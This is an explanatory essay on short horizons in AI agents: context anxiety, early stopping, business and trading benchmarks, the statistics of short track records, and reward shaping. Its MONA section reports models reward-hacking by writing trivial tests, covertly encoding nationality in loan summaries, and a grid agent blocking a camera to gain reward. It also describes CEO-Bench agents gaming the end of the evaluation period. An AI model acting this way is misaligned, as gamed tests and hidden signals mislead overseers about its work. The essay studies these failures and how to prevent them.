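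Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports the same behaviour in Sonnet 4.5, which ended tasks too early as it approached its context limit. This is sometimes called "context anxiety". Anthropic first tried compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary and lets the model continue, but this was not enough. The engineers had to start a new session with an empty context window and a written account of the work so far. This method is more expensive and can lose information, but the new session begins with no sign of an approaching limit.

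According to the blog post *A Harness Is a Hypothesis About What the Model Cannot Do Yet*, the behaviour was less severe in Claude Opus 4.5 than in earlier models, and Opus 4.5 could work through one continuous session with compaction. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic could also stop dividing long jobs into shorter stretches. The post does not cover Opus 5 and 5.5, which Anthropic has since released.

*Lost in Context* (July 2026) examined models that declare a problem unsolvable without seriously trying it. Models showing context anxiety overestimated the tokens they would need by about 24 percent, while those that attempted the problem underestimated them by 19 percent. The paper suggests that the high estimates cause the models to give up.

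Either error can lead a model to choose tasks badly. Suppose a model has 100,000 tokens left and attempts a task only if its estimate fits. If it overestimates by 24 percent, it gives up on every task that needs more than about 81,000 tokens, including many it could finish. If it underestimates by 19 percent, it starts tasks that need up to about 123,000 tokens and runs out on those that need more than 100,000. A model could behave in either way without having any particular attitude to risk. The comparison also doesn't show whether high estimates cause models to give up, since a model that finds a problem difficult might both expect a long solution and abandon it.

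### Stopping before the evidence is in

Agents can also stop early when there is no apparent limit. In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models tasks that required them to discover hidden rules by experiment. In one, the model entered pairs of letter sequences and had to work out the five rules that transformed them. In another, it crossed imaginary organisms to learn how they inherited traits. The score depended on the explanation the model submitted at the end.

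Some models submitted too early, so the researchers compared runs with a fixed number of experiments to runs in which the model chose when to stop. In the sequence task, the models averaged 54 to 99 tool calls when the number of experiments was fixed, but only 18 to 25 when they could stop freely.

Stopping early did not always lower the score. Qwen3-235B lost about 6 points in the sequence task when it could choose when to stop. DeepSeek-V3 cut its tool calls in the genetics task from 71 to 12 and scored slightly better. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 4 points in the genetics task and a third task set on a grid. Luo and colleagues suggest that the fixed number of experiments had been too small for Gemini, but it made fewer tool calls in both tasks when it was free to continue. Gemini may have improved because a shorter record of experiments was easier for it to use.

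These results are poor evidence of risk avoidance. Another experiment uses only a few tokens and makes the final answer less likely to be wrong, so an agent that dislikes risk would usually continue. An agent that gives heavy weight to early token use might stop, but so might one that wrongly thinks it has found the rules. Overconfidence seems more likely for Qwen3-235B, which stopped early and then gave worse explanations. To distinguish between these two causes, researchers could ask each model how sure it is just before it submits its answer. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show whether current models still stop too soon.

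### A simulated company with 500 days or 50

Running a business requires early spending, which a short horizon should discourage. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a software company that starts with $1 million and no customers. An agent sets prices, buys advertising and pays for research over 500 days. It often pays costs immediately but receives the revenue weeks later. The final score is the company's cash on the last day, and the company goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero.

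Each of 16 models had three attempts, and only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ever finished with more money than they started with. Fable 5's best run ended with $12.6 million, less than the $15.8 million earned by a simple set of fixed rules that used no language model.

The researchers then told agents to maximise cash over 50 days instead of 500. No model they tested finished above the starting balance of $1 million. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agents are weak even at short-term goals. This is plausible, but the starting balance is hard to beat when advertising and research have only 50 days to pay for themselves. The best plan might be to spend almost nothing. Comparing the agents with a good set of rules for 50 days would show how much of the shortfall they could have avoided.

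Whatever the best plan was, the result reflects a failure of skill rather than a refusal to accept early costs. Agents that spend money they can't recover in the time available are either failing to adjust to the shorter horizon or spending badly. An agent that refused all early costs would keep most of its starting cash, apart from any unavoidable expenses.

The full simulation offers a better example of caution. According to the memos Claude Opus 4.7 wrote during its best run, it soon settled into spending less, waiting and protecting its cash. It still lost 93 percent of its money in that run, ending with about $71,000. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt in its three attempts, but its best result was $365,000. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt twice and earned $11.3 million in its third attempt, an average of about $3.8 million across the three.

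Opus 4.7's memos are consistent with a refusal to accept early losses, since it cut spending that might have brought in customers later, but they don't establish the motive. A manager who can't find profitable customers should also stop buying advertising, and the weaker models in the study were poor at finding them. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20 put less of their advertising money into the best channel for each group of customers than they would have by choosing at random, and made large errors when forecasting their own cash four weeks ahead. An agent that forecasts this badly can't tell a worthwhile early loss from a wasteful one. Testing whether Opus 4.7 still hoarded cash when given accurate forecasts would show whether caution or ignorance was responsible.

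The most successful agents responded to the approaching end of the evaluation period. GPT-5.6 Sol built up its customers quickly and then let the number fall to zero by day 420. Fable 5 kept its customers until the final week, but its cash forecast for the last five weeks showed operating costs falling from $35,000 to $7,000 a week. Both were acting sensibly, rather than showing timidity or a lack of skill, because the score gave no value to a company that could still earn money on day 501. An owner who expected to keep the business would consider GPT-5.6 Sol's strategy disastrous.

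### Rewarding a reply or a whole conversation

The experiments so far change the situation of a finished model. Developers can also change the reward period during training, by choosing how much of a conversation each reward covers. Many chat models learn from ratings of single replies. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue in *CollabLLM* that such ratings discourage clarifying questions, because a question takes up a user's turn and produces nothing useful until later.

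Suppose a user takes one minute to answer a question and five minutes to read a draft. If the model writes a draft without asking, it misunderstands the request 60 percent of the time, and if it asks first, it always gets it right. Writing without asking therefore wastes three minutes of the user's time on average, while asking takes only one. A reward that covers only the next reply counts the minute spent answering but not the time wasted reading, and it may also give the draft credit for looking complete, so the model learns to guess instead of asking.

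A guess is also the riskier choice, since it leads to either a quick success or a wasted draft. So a short reward period makes the model accept more variable results to avoid a small, certain loss.

Wu and colleagues instead reward a reply for its estimated effect on the rest of the conversation. After each candidate reply, a second language model plays the user and the conversation continues for a few turns. The researchers score several continuations on whether the task succeeds, how much text the user has to deal with and how well the model interacts, and use the average score as the reward for the original reply. A clarifying question can earn a high reward if it tends to lead to a better result.

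The trained models performed 18.5 percent better than the baselines on average across writing, programming and mathematics tasks, and language model judges rated their interaction 46.3 percent higher. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6 percent and the time users spent fell by 10.4 percent. The fall in time matters most here because it indicates that the extra questions saved users more time than they took.

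The baselines were versions of the same model without this training, so these figures combine the effect of a longer reward period with the effect of training on such conversations. In a narrower comparison that kept the training and changed only the reward, models also did better when the reward took later turns into account than when it scored the immediate reply. In Ma and colleagues' experiment with phone and computer tasks, agents skipped necessary steps when each further turn reduced the reward. In both cases, models did less preparatory work when the reward favoured quick results. Neither experiment measured how models choose between steady and variable outcomes with the same average, so neither can show that training with short reward periods makes a model risk-averse.

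The method also depends on how accurate the simulated user is. If the simulation underestimates how much questions annoy real people, the model will learn to ask too many. The reward still covers only the rest of the conversation or the next few turns. A program that runs correctly in the chat but fails a month later receives the full reward, so training gives the model no more incentive than before to use an extra turn to make the program last.

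## How can a short evaluation window mislead about an agent's risk?

An evaluation window can affect how much risk an owner ends up with even if no agent responds to it. Agents that know about a window may gamble as it closes, but the window can also influence which agents someone chooses to deploy, copy or fund. If that person relies on short-run results, they will tend to favour agents whose losses are rare and large.

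### Losses that have not happened yet

An agent that has a 99 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 1 percent chance of losing 150 in each period has an expected result of 0.99 − 1.50 = −0.51 per period, so its owner would be better off without it. The chance that an evaluation of n periods includes no loss is 0.99ⁿ, which is 89 percent for 12 periods and 37 percent for 100. Similarly, an insurer that charges too little for earthquake cover collects steady premiums and pays no claims until an earthquake happens.

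A better agent can easily look worse. Suppose a second agent earns 0.5 per period on average, with normally distributed results and a standard deviation of 2, so it loses money in about 40 percent of periods. The table shows how often the first agent finishes ahead of the second.

| Periods tested | Chance the first agent shows no loss | Chance it beats the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 89% | 72% |
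| 50 | 61% | 58% |
| 100 | 37% | 36% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 5% |

Repeating the short test doesn't help if the developer judges each test separately. Suppose a developer starts with 50 agents of each kind and, after every 12 periods, discards those that lost money over those 12. After five rounds, about 27 of the first kind remain but only 17 of the second. If the developer had added up all 60 periods before discarding any agents, about 27 of the first kind and 49 of the second would have remained. Both methods use the same results, but adding them up lets the second agent's good stretches cancel its bad ones, as in the series of bets that Samuelson's colleague would have accepted.

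*Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, a *Journal of Finance* paper on fund management, describes strategies with very rare and large losses as especially well suited to disguising luck as skill.

Short windows also penalise the opposite pattern, in which small losses are frequent and large gains are rare. An agent that has a 99 percent chance of losing 1 and a 1 percent chance of gaining 150 each period earns 0.51 per period on average, but it has an 89 percent chance of losing in all of its first 12 periods. A developer who selects on short-run results will usually reject it, for much the same reason that a myopic agent refuses an early loss.

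### What a clean record can rule out

If an agent has gone n trials without a failure, how likely could a failure still be? Let p be the chance of failure per trial, and assume that p is constant and the trials are independent. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

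When p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 periods without a loss, the chance of a loss per period could still be as high as 3 percent. At that rate, the first agent above would lose 3.53 per period on average. It breaks even when the chance of a loss is 1 in 151, so an overseer would need about 450 periods without a loss to be reasonably confident that the agent at least breaks even. With monthly results, that would take more than 37 years.

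The rule limits how often failures happen but not how bad they are. If the first agent's rare loss were 15,000 instead of 150, its record before the first loss would be the same. An overseer has to estimate the size of the loss from other information, such as what the agent owns, what it has promised to pay or which systems it can change.

### How slowly an average settles

Ordinary fluctuations also make short records unreliable. Investors often judge results by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a safe investment divided by its standard deviation, which earlier came to roughly 0.3 a year for shares. If a strategy has yearly mean m and standard deviation d, and each year is independent, the standard error of its average after T years is d/√T. The average is then about

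m√T / d

standard errors above zero. With a ratio of 0.3, this reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for separating skill from luck, when T = (2/0.3)², or about 44 years. A strategy that really has this ratio still has only an even chance of passing the threshold by then. An 80 percent chance would take about 90 years. Better strategies reveal themselves sooner. A ratio of 1 needs four years to reach two standard errors, and a ratio of 2 needs one.

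Recording results more often doesn't shorten the time needed to estimate an agent's average gain. Daily results give about 252 times as many observations as yearly ones, but the average daily gain is 252 times smaller and the standard deviation only about 16 times smaller. The two effects cancel, so certainty about the average depends on how much time the record covers.

Testing two agents on the same days can be much quicker than testing either one alone, because movements that affect both agents cancel out. For two agents with the same standard deviation, detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations per year takes about 89 years if their results are uncorrelated and about nine years if the correlation is 0.9.

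These calculations assume that the record contains a representative sample of the fluctuations. Before its first loss, the agent with hidden losses gains exactly 1 every period, so its measured standard deviation is zero and its Sharpe ratio is infinite. An overseer who trusted the formula would conclude that a short record was enough to judge the agent.

Sharpe ratios from short windows are also hard to interpret when the window covers a strong market. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), Qian, Peng and colleagues report two months of live trading by language model agents. One agent trading Tesla shares had an annualized Sharpe ratio of 6.47, but simply holding the shares had a ratio of 6.00, because they rose 47 percent during the test.

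Adjusting for risk can make a ranking based on a short evaluation window less stable. In *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, Xue (2026) ran 12 trading policies on simulated markets, with 12 decisions per run. The policies traded the same price paths twice, first with nearly ideal execution and then with a delay and some trading costs. Xue compared the two rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. In a volatile market with two assets, agreement was 0.70 when Xue ranked the policies by total return but 0.21 when he ranked them by Sharpe ratio, though the interval around the lower figure is wide (0.00 to 0.52). With only 12 returns, changing one or two of them can greatly alter the measured standard deviation, which the Sharpe ratio divides by, while hardly affecting the total.

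### Managers who imitate skill

In the examples so far, the losses were hidden by accident, but a fund manager can hide the risk of loss on purpose. Suppose a skilled manager beats a safe investment by 10 percent every year. A manager with no skill can place a bet each year that has a 10 in 11 chance of gaining 10 percent and a 1 in 11 chance of losing the whole fund. The bet gains nothing on average, but there is a 62 percent chance that the two managers will have identical records after five years.

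Imitating the skilled manager pays well. If each fund holds $100 million, pays out its gains every year and charges a fee of 20 percent of those gains, the skilled manager earns $10 million in five years, while the imitator earns $7.6 million on average. The imitator still earns $6.2 million on average if investors hold back all the fees for five years and cancel them after a collapse.

Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, derive exact limits on how much unskilled managers can earn in this way. The amount remains substantial even if the contract postpones payment, takes back earlier bonuses or penalizes poor results. They prove that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers using only their past returns. An earlier version, *The Hedge Fund Game* (2008), also showed that without penalties for poor results, an unskilled manager can collect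 at least as much in fees per dollar of expected return as the most skilled one.

A very long record would expose the imitator in this example, who has less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 50 years. But managers expect payment long before that, and an imitator who fails can keep the fees already collected. Foster and Young conclude that changing how managers are paid will not remove the problem unless investors can also see the managers' positions and strategies. A developer who selects trading programs can usually inspect their trades, and this result is a reason to do that instead of relying on returns.

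### What the trading benchmarks found

Several groups now test language models as traders, and their results illustrate how much a ranking can depend on the evaluation window. For *STOCKBENCH* (2025), Chen, Yao and colleagues gave 13 models $100,000 each to trade 20 large American stocks over 82 trading days. Averaged over three runs, the models' returns ranged from −2.8 to 2.5 percent. Buying equal amounts of all 20 stocks and holding them earned 0.4 percent. Eight of the 13 models earned more, although the abstract describes most as struggling to beat this strategy.

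Chen and colleagues also ranked the models in a falling market, from January to April 2025, and a rising one, from May to August. The order changed considerably, with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, going from last place to first. The researchers suggest that some models may suit certain market conditions, but two windows are too few to establish this. GPT-OSS-120B also had the most variable returns in the main test, with a standard deviation of almost 4 points between runs, and a model with such variable results will often finish near one end of a ranking by chance.

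A much longer test weakened some earlier claims that investing strategies based on large language models (LLMs) succeed. Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, note that earlier studies tested their systems for between three months and two years, some on as few as three stocks. They built a testing framework, FINSABER, and used it to test two of these systems, FinMem and FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024. They drew stocks from historical S&P 500 lists, including companies that had since left the stock market. Leaving those companies out would have favoured strategies that buy companies likely to fail.

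With randomly chosen stocks, holding them earned 6.7 percent a year, while FinAgent earned 4.5 percent and FinMem lost 0.1 percent. With stocks that had recently risen, FinAgent earned 14.0 percent and holding earned 9.9 percent, but FinAgent's Sharpe ratio was 0.10, compared with 0.38 for holding. Neither system had a statistically significant alpha, the return left after accounting for the strategy's exposure to market risk.

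Both systems were too cautious in good years and too bold in bad ones. In years when the S&P 500 rose at least 20 percent, FinAgent's Sharpe ratio was 0.12, compared with 0.61 for holding. In years when the index fell at least 20 percent, FinAgent's ratio was −0.38, compared with −0.28 for holding. A test covering only good years or only bad years would have missed one of these faults. The evidence about bad years is limited, however, because 2008 was the only such year in the two decades tested.

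Li and colleagues also give an example in which a slightly longer window seems to reverse a result, though differences between runs and models probably explain much of the reversal. FinMem gained 23 percent trading Microsoft in a six-month test but lost 22 percent in an eight-month test that started a day earlier. This is poor evidence about the length of the window because the figures come from different papers' runs and Microsoft's shares rose by roughly 9 percent in the extra two months. When Li and colleagues repeated the six-month test, FinMem gained 13 percent with one language model and lost 7 percent with another.

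Short windows can hide large gains too. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), Zhu, Zhao and colleagues tested language models on 300 large Chinese stocks, using ten windows of about 43 trading days and one of 548 days. The table shows results for three of the models, which received invented stock names and relative dates instead of the real ones.

| Model | Median return, short windows | Return, long window |
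|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −1.4% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −1.4% | 59% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | −4.1% | 61% |

The Chinese market itself had the same pattern. It gained 37 percent over the long window, but its median change in the short windows was close to zero. Two of the ten short windows, with gains of 24 and 12 percent, contained nearly all of the rise. The median doesn't reflect the size of those two gains, and it wouldn't reflect the size of two crashes either. An average would have reflected the gains, but would have depended heavily on whether the researchers happened to choose those two windows.

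The results over the long window don't establish that the models chose stocks well either. Zhu and colleagues separated each model's return into the part due to the general market, the part due to broad styles such as buying recent winners, and the part due to choosing particular stocks. This last part was negative for nine of the ten models and only slightly positive for the tenth, Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest return but ranked sixth at choosing stocks.

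*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, November 2026) gives the most direct evidence about luck. The benchmark tested six models in 91 runs, covering the rising market of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In the 2026 market, the best and worst models were only 8.7 points apart, so a single run of about a year couldn't reliably rank most of them.

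None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, but the standard error was about 7.2 percent a year, so only an alpha of about 14 percent a year or more would have been significant. With that much noise, detecting a real advantage of 2 percent a year would take about 52 years. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3 percent a year, with an interval from −4.7 to 0.1 percent, which makes a useful advantage unlikely.

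The direction of the market also affected which attitude to risk looked best. In 2022, when the American market fell 18.6 percent, all six models lost less than the market on average, because they held much of their money in cash. Claude Haiku 5.5 did best, gaining 1.4 percent in its one run with hidden names and dates, and was almost unaffected by market movements. In 2026 it gained only 2.4 percent, while the market gained 12.1 percent. Someone who selected agents on 2022 alone would have chosen one that took hardly any risk, while a rising year would have favoured agents that held more stock.

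An evaluation that covered only a calm year would have missed how the agents behaved in the 2020 crash. On average, they had 69 percent of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14 percent at its lowest point and 42 percent at the end of June, after most of the recovery. They had sold as the market fell and missed much of the rebound.

Testing on older periods creates another problem, because a language model may remember them. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved in 2022 without giving it any data, and its answers had a correlation of 0.69 with the real movements. Researchers can avoid this by testing only on the months after a model's training data ends, but such windows are short. Hiding names and dates allows longer tests. When Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify the hidden stocks, the best model's first guess was right at most 3 percent of the time.

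### Can many short tests replace one long test?

An overseer of AI agents needn't wait decades for every result, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a program at once, which nobody can do with a fund manager. The rule of three depends on the number of trials, so 25 separate tests of 12 periods are as informative as one test of 300 periods if every period is independent and the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on its past. With either design, the agent with hidden losses has a 95 percent chance of showing at least one loss. The developer needs to pool the results of the 25 tests instead of counting how many went well.

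Wang used a version of this approach, scoring each trade separately. Across 9,101 purchases and sales, the average trade did 0.10 percentage points worse than the market over the next five days, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.09. This method would almost certainly have detected an average advantage of 0.3 points per trade, even though the yearly returns were too noisy to show much. Scoring trades separately tests whether an agent chooses good stocks, but not whether it bets too much on them or sells everything in a crash, and those decisions largely determine its risk.

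Many short tests are a good substitute when failures come from chance events that each test draws afresh, such as a misread instruction or an unlucky choice by the model. They fail when the tests share the same luck. If n results have the same variance and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. With ρ = 0.1, 100 tests are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of tests is worth more than ten. A crash is an extreme case. If crashes happen in one year out of ten, there is a 90 percent chance that a thousand agents tested in the same year will all avoid one. A thousand clean records then provide only one year's evidence about crashes, and the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly chance of a crash is still 95 percent. Running more random seeds on the same market data has the same limitation, as Wang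 points out.

Short tests miss slow harms for a different reason, which is that no copy of the agent runs long enough to reach them. The score in CEO-Bench likewise missed anything after day 500. Suppose a coding agent makes each change slightly harder for people to understand, and the program becomes impossible to repair after 2,000 changes. Ten thousand tests of 50 changes each would cover half a million changes without revealing the problem. The rule of three would put the chance of failure below 1 in 100,000 per change, but the rule assumes that this chance is constant, which would be false here. It would help to start some tests from programs that the agent had already changed many times, but someone would first have to let the agent make those changes.

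Results can also compound when each one changes how much the agent has left to use. Suppose an agent stakes all of its money on a coin toss in every period, gaining 50 percent if it wins and losing 40 percent if it loses. A developer who gives each copy fresh money and tests it for one period will find an average gain of 5 percent. But one win followed by one loss turns $100 into $150 and then $90. After 100 periods with equal numbers of wins and losses, only about 50 cents would remain. The average over all possible runs still grows by 5 percent per period because a few runs produce enormous gains, but only about 14 percent of runs end with more money than they started with. Testing more copies for one period would estimate the 5 percent more accurately, but it would not show that most copies would lose nearly everything over 100 periods.

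## What is gained by a short period, and can its costs be avoided?

A short test reveals little about rare or slow losses, but an agent that learned only from its long-run total would learn very slowly. Suppose a run has 100 steps and each reward includes independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. If an action affects only the reward for its own step, an agent that sees each reward has to detect the effect against noise with a standard deviation of 1. If it sees only the total, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, so it needs 100 times as many runs to estimate the effect equally well. The total also doesn't show which of the 100 actions made the difference.

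Chen, Wang and Qu (*The Horizon Gap*, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on language model agents that carry out long tasks. They found that a single pass or fail at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by adding feedback on individual steps, in both training and evaluation. They also warn that the training feedback and the evaluation feedback may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If those assumptions are wrong, the evaluation will miss the mistakes that the training introduced.

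An agent can also learn mostly from short-term feedback and use long-term feedback only to choose among the policies it has learned. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) describes a video service that sees clicks immediately but subscription renewals only once a month. The method uses clicks to learn a small set of reasonable ways to rank videos, some of which remove suspected clickbait more aggressively than others, and then uses renewals to choose among them. In a numerical example with 50 parameters, the clicks are enough to learn 49 of them, and the method needs about 98 percent less long-term data. The saving would be smaller if clicks were a worse guide to renewals.

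### When a short horizon gives a better plan

An agent that plans ahead usually has to estimate a model of what its actions lead to from limited data. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that such an agent can do better by planning with a lower discount factor than the one its owner cares about. If the agent has tried each action only five times, some actions will have gone well by luck, and a far-sighted plan may depend on many of these lucky results.

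Their explanation starts by counting the policies that could be best under some model, for a fixed set of rewards. With γ = 0 and no ties, only one policy qualifies, the one that always takes the highest immediate reward. Raising γ can add policies to this set but never removes any. In a task with 10 states and two actions, the set eventually contains at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies, unless the highest reward is available in every state. With more policies to choose from, a bad one is more likely to look best by chance. This is overfitting, and a restriction that reduces it, such as a lower γ, is a form of regularisation.

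Jiang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how much worse the agent's policy can be than the best one. Let H be the effective horizon its owner cares about, h the effective horizon it plans with, and n the number of times it has tried each action in each state. With high probability,

loss ≤ largest reward × [(H − h) + 2h² × √(L/2n)]

where L is a logarithm that depends on the number of states, actions and candidate policies. The first term is the cost of ignoring distant rewards, and it shrinks as h grows. The second is the cost of trusting an inaccurate model, and it grows at least as fast as the square of h. If we treat L as fixed, the bound is lowest at h = √(2n/L)/4, so four times as much data justifies a horizon twice as long.

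The bound is much too conservative for choosing γ in practice. With 10 states, two actions and 95 percent confidence, choosing γ by the bound gives a 10-step horizon only after about 11,000 trials of each action in each state. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested the idea on 1,000 random tasks of this size with a true γ of 0.99. They gave the agent data from 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten steps each. The best γ for planning averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. An agent that doesn't know the true model can choose γ by testing its plans on data it has set aside. This did nearly as well as the best fixed γ for each amount of data.

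These tasks suit short horizons because each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states, so the effects of a choice fade within a few steps and the agent loses little by ignoring them. In the earlier example with a permanent fall, an agent with γ below 0.909 takes the risk even if it knows the exact probabilities. A low γ makes an agent less likely to be misled by chance patterns in the data, but it also makes the agent disregard lasting harms that the data correctly show.

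Later studies support the basic result. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) again found that intermediate values of γ worked best and that the best value rose as the model improved. In *POMRL* (2022), prior knowledge of the task made the best horizon longer, as extra data did. The method in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets a separate horizon for each state based on the model's errors there, and learned more efficiently than the alternatives.

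The evidence is more mixed for agents that can observe only part of their situation. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (2024) finds that short horizons may be especially useful for them when data are limited. But these agents often have to gather information before they act, and a low γ discourages this. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that values both reward and information with one that plans only for reward. With γ = 0.99, the first agent's success rate was 7 percentage points higher in a diagnosis task and 22 points higher in another task. With γ = 0.9, the two agents behaved identically and made only a few observations before acting.

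### Shortening the horizon on purpose

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shortens the horizon for a different reason, to keep an agent from learning plans that its overseers don't understand. The paper addresses reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. Some hacks take several steps. For example, an agent might disable a check and later exploit its absence. Ordinary training teaches the first step by crediting it with the rewards that follow.

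MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, removes that credit. At each step, training favours the action with the highest value of

reward for this step + overseer's approval

where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent's own horizon is one step, so all the foresight in the training signal comes from the overseer.

In the main experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems by first writing ten tests and then writing a program to pass them. An unchanged copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness. The program's main reward was the share of those tests it passed. The reward for writing tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program.

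Suppose careful tests are rated 0.9 and the program passes 70 percent of them, while trivial tests are rated 0.8 and the program passes them all. In ordinary training, the total reward is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.70 = 0.79 for careful tests and 0.1 × 0.8 + 1.00 = 1.08 for trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the reward for the first step is only the weighted rating, which is 0.09 for careful tests and 0.08 for trivial ones, so the model learns to write careful tests.

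Farquhar and colleagues trained the model ten times with each method on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary method produced strong reward hacking. When asked to write a program that sorts a list, one model trained this way wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA sorted the list. The ordinary models scored higher on their own tests, but the MONA models did better on independent tests. Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from whether the reward for the program counted towards the choice of tests.

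The result also depends on the rater. In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) objected that trivial tests can be correct, so a rater that checked only correctness would not favour careful tests over trivial ones. Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, replied that the rater probably also favoured more comprehensive tests, as a human would, and that a model would not drift towards trivial tests unless rewarded for it. The team had not tested a rater that judged correctness alone. MONA therefore needs an overseer who at least slightly prefers the honest first step, or a model that already tends to take it.

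The overseer must also judge actions without seeing how they turn out. In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then used its summaries to approve or reject them. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted every correct decision, while income and expenses predicted 70 percent. Under ordinary training, but not with MONA, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries without mentioning it. The hidden signals returned, however, when the approval came from letting an unchanged model make the decision and scoring the result. Rewards based on simulated futures, like those in CollabLLM, can therefore restore the incentive that MONA removes.

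In a third experiment, an agent on a small grid could cheat by blocking a camera to collect a reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released training data that the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 percent of runs, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it had probably not learned to do much. The absence of cheating is therefore weak evidence that learned overseers are safe.

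### What the overseer cannot see

In the gamble that costs 3 and then pays 10 or 0, a MONA agent values paying the 3 at −3 plus the overseer's approval. If the overseer correctly expects an average receipt of 5, the total is 2 and the agent pays. If the overseer values the later receipt at only 2, the total is −1 and the agent refuses, however often the gamble would have paid off. An overseer who dislikes early losses can pass that dislike on to the agent in the same way.

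Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a mistake and later called it brilliant. MONA would probably not have taught it, because no overseer could have seen its value in advance. An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer. If the approval equals the expected result of continuing with an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert, and if the approval equals the value of the best policy, the agent's policy is also the best. In 2025 the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because the lost performance outweighed the danger.

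A compromise is to let the agent look a few steps ahead and leave the rest to the overseer. On the grid, longer horizons tended to improve performance but also led to more cheating. But a slightly longer horizon can also reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues describe a task in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

### Frequent feedback that leaves the goal unchanged

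Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to give an agent extra feedback at every step without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state that says roughly how promising it is, and replaces each reward with

reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

For a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions are

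[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. The same happens to every state in between, so after T steps the additions come to

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The agent can't change its first state, so the second term is the same for every policy. The first term is zero if the designer sets Φ to 0 wherever the task ends. If the task never ends, this term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In either case, the ranking of policies doesn't change, however badly the designer chose Φ for the other states.

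Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of addition is safe for every task. For example, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a bonus for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus on each lap. With a potential, moving away subtracts as much reward as moving closer added, so without discounting a full circle adds no reward.

In the gamble that costs 3, let Φ be 0 at the start and the end, and 5, the average receipt, after the payment. Without discounting, the reward for paying changes from −3 to −3 + 5 = 2, and the reward at the next step changes from 10 or 0 to 5 or −5. The totals are still 7 and −3. The table shows the effect on several of the earlier agents, which accept the gamble when their score is above zero.

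| Agent | Coin toss, original | Coin toss, shaped | Sure 5, original | Sure 5, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, whole run | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cut-off after the first step | −3 | 2 | −3 | 2 |
| Losses double, step by step | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| Penalty on per-step variance | −1.85 | −0.35 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| Discounts with γ = 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

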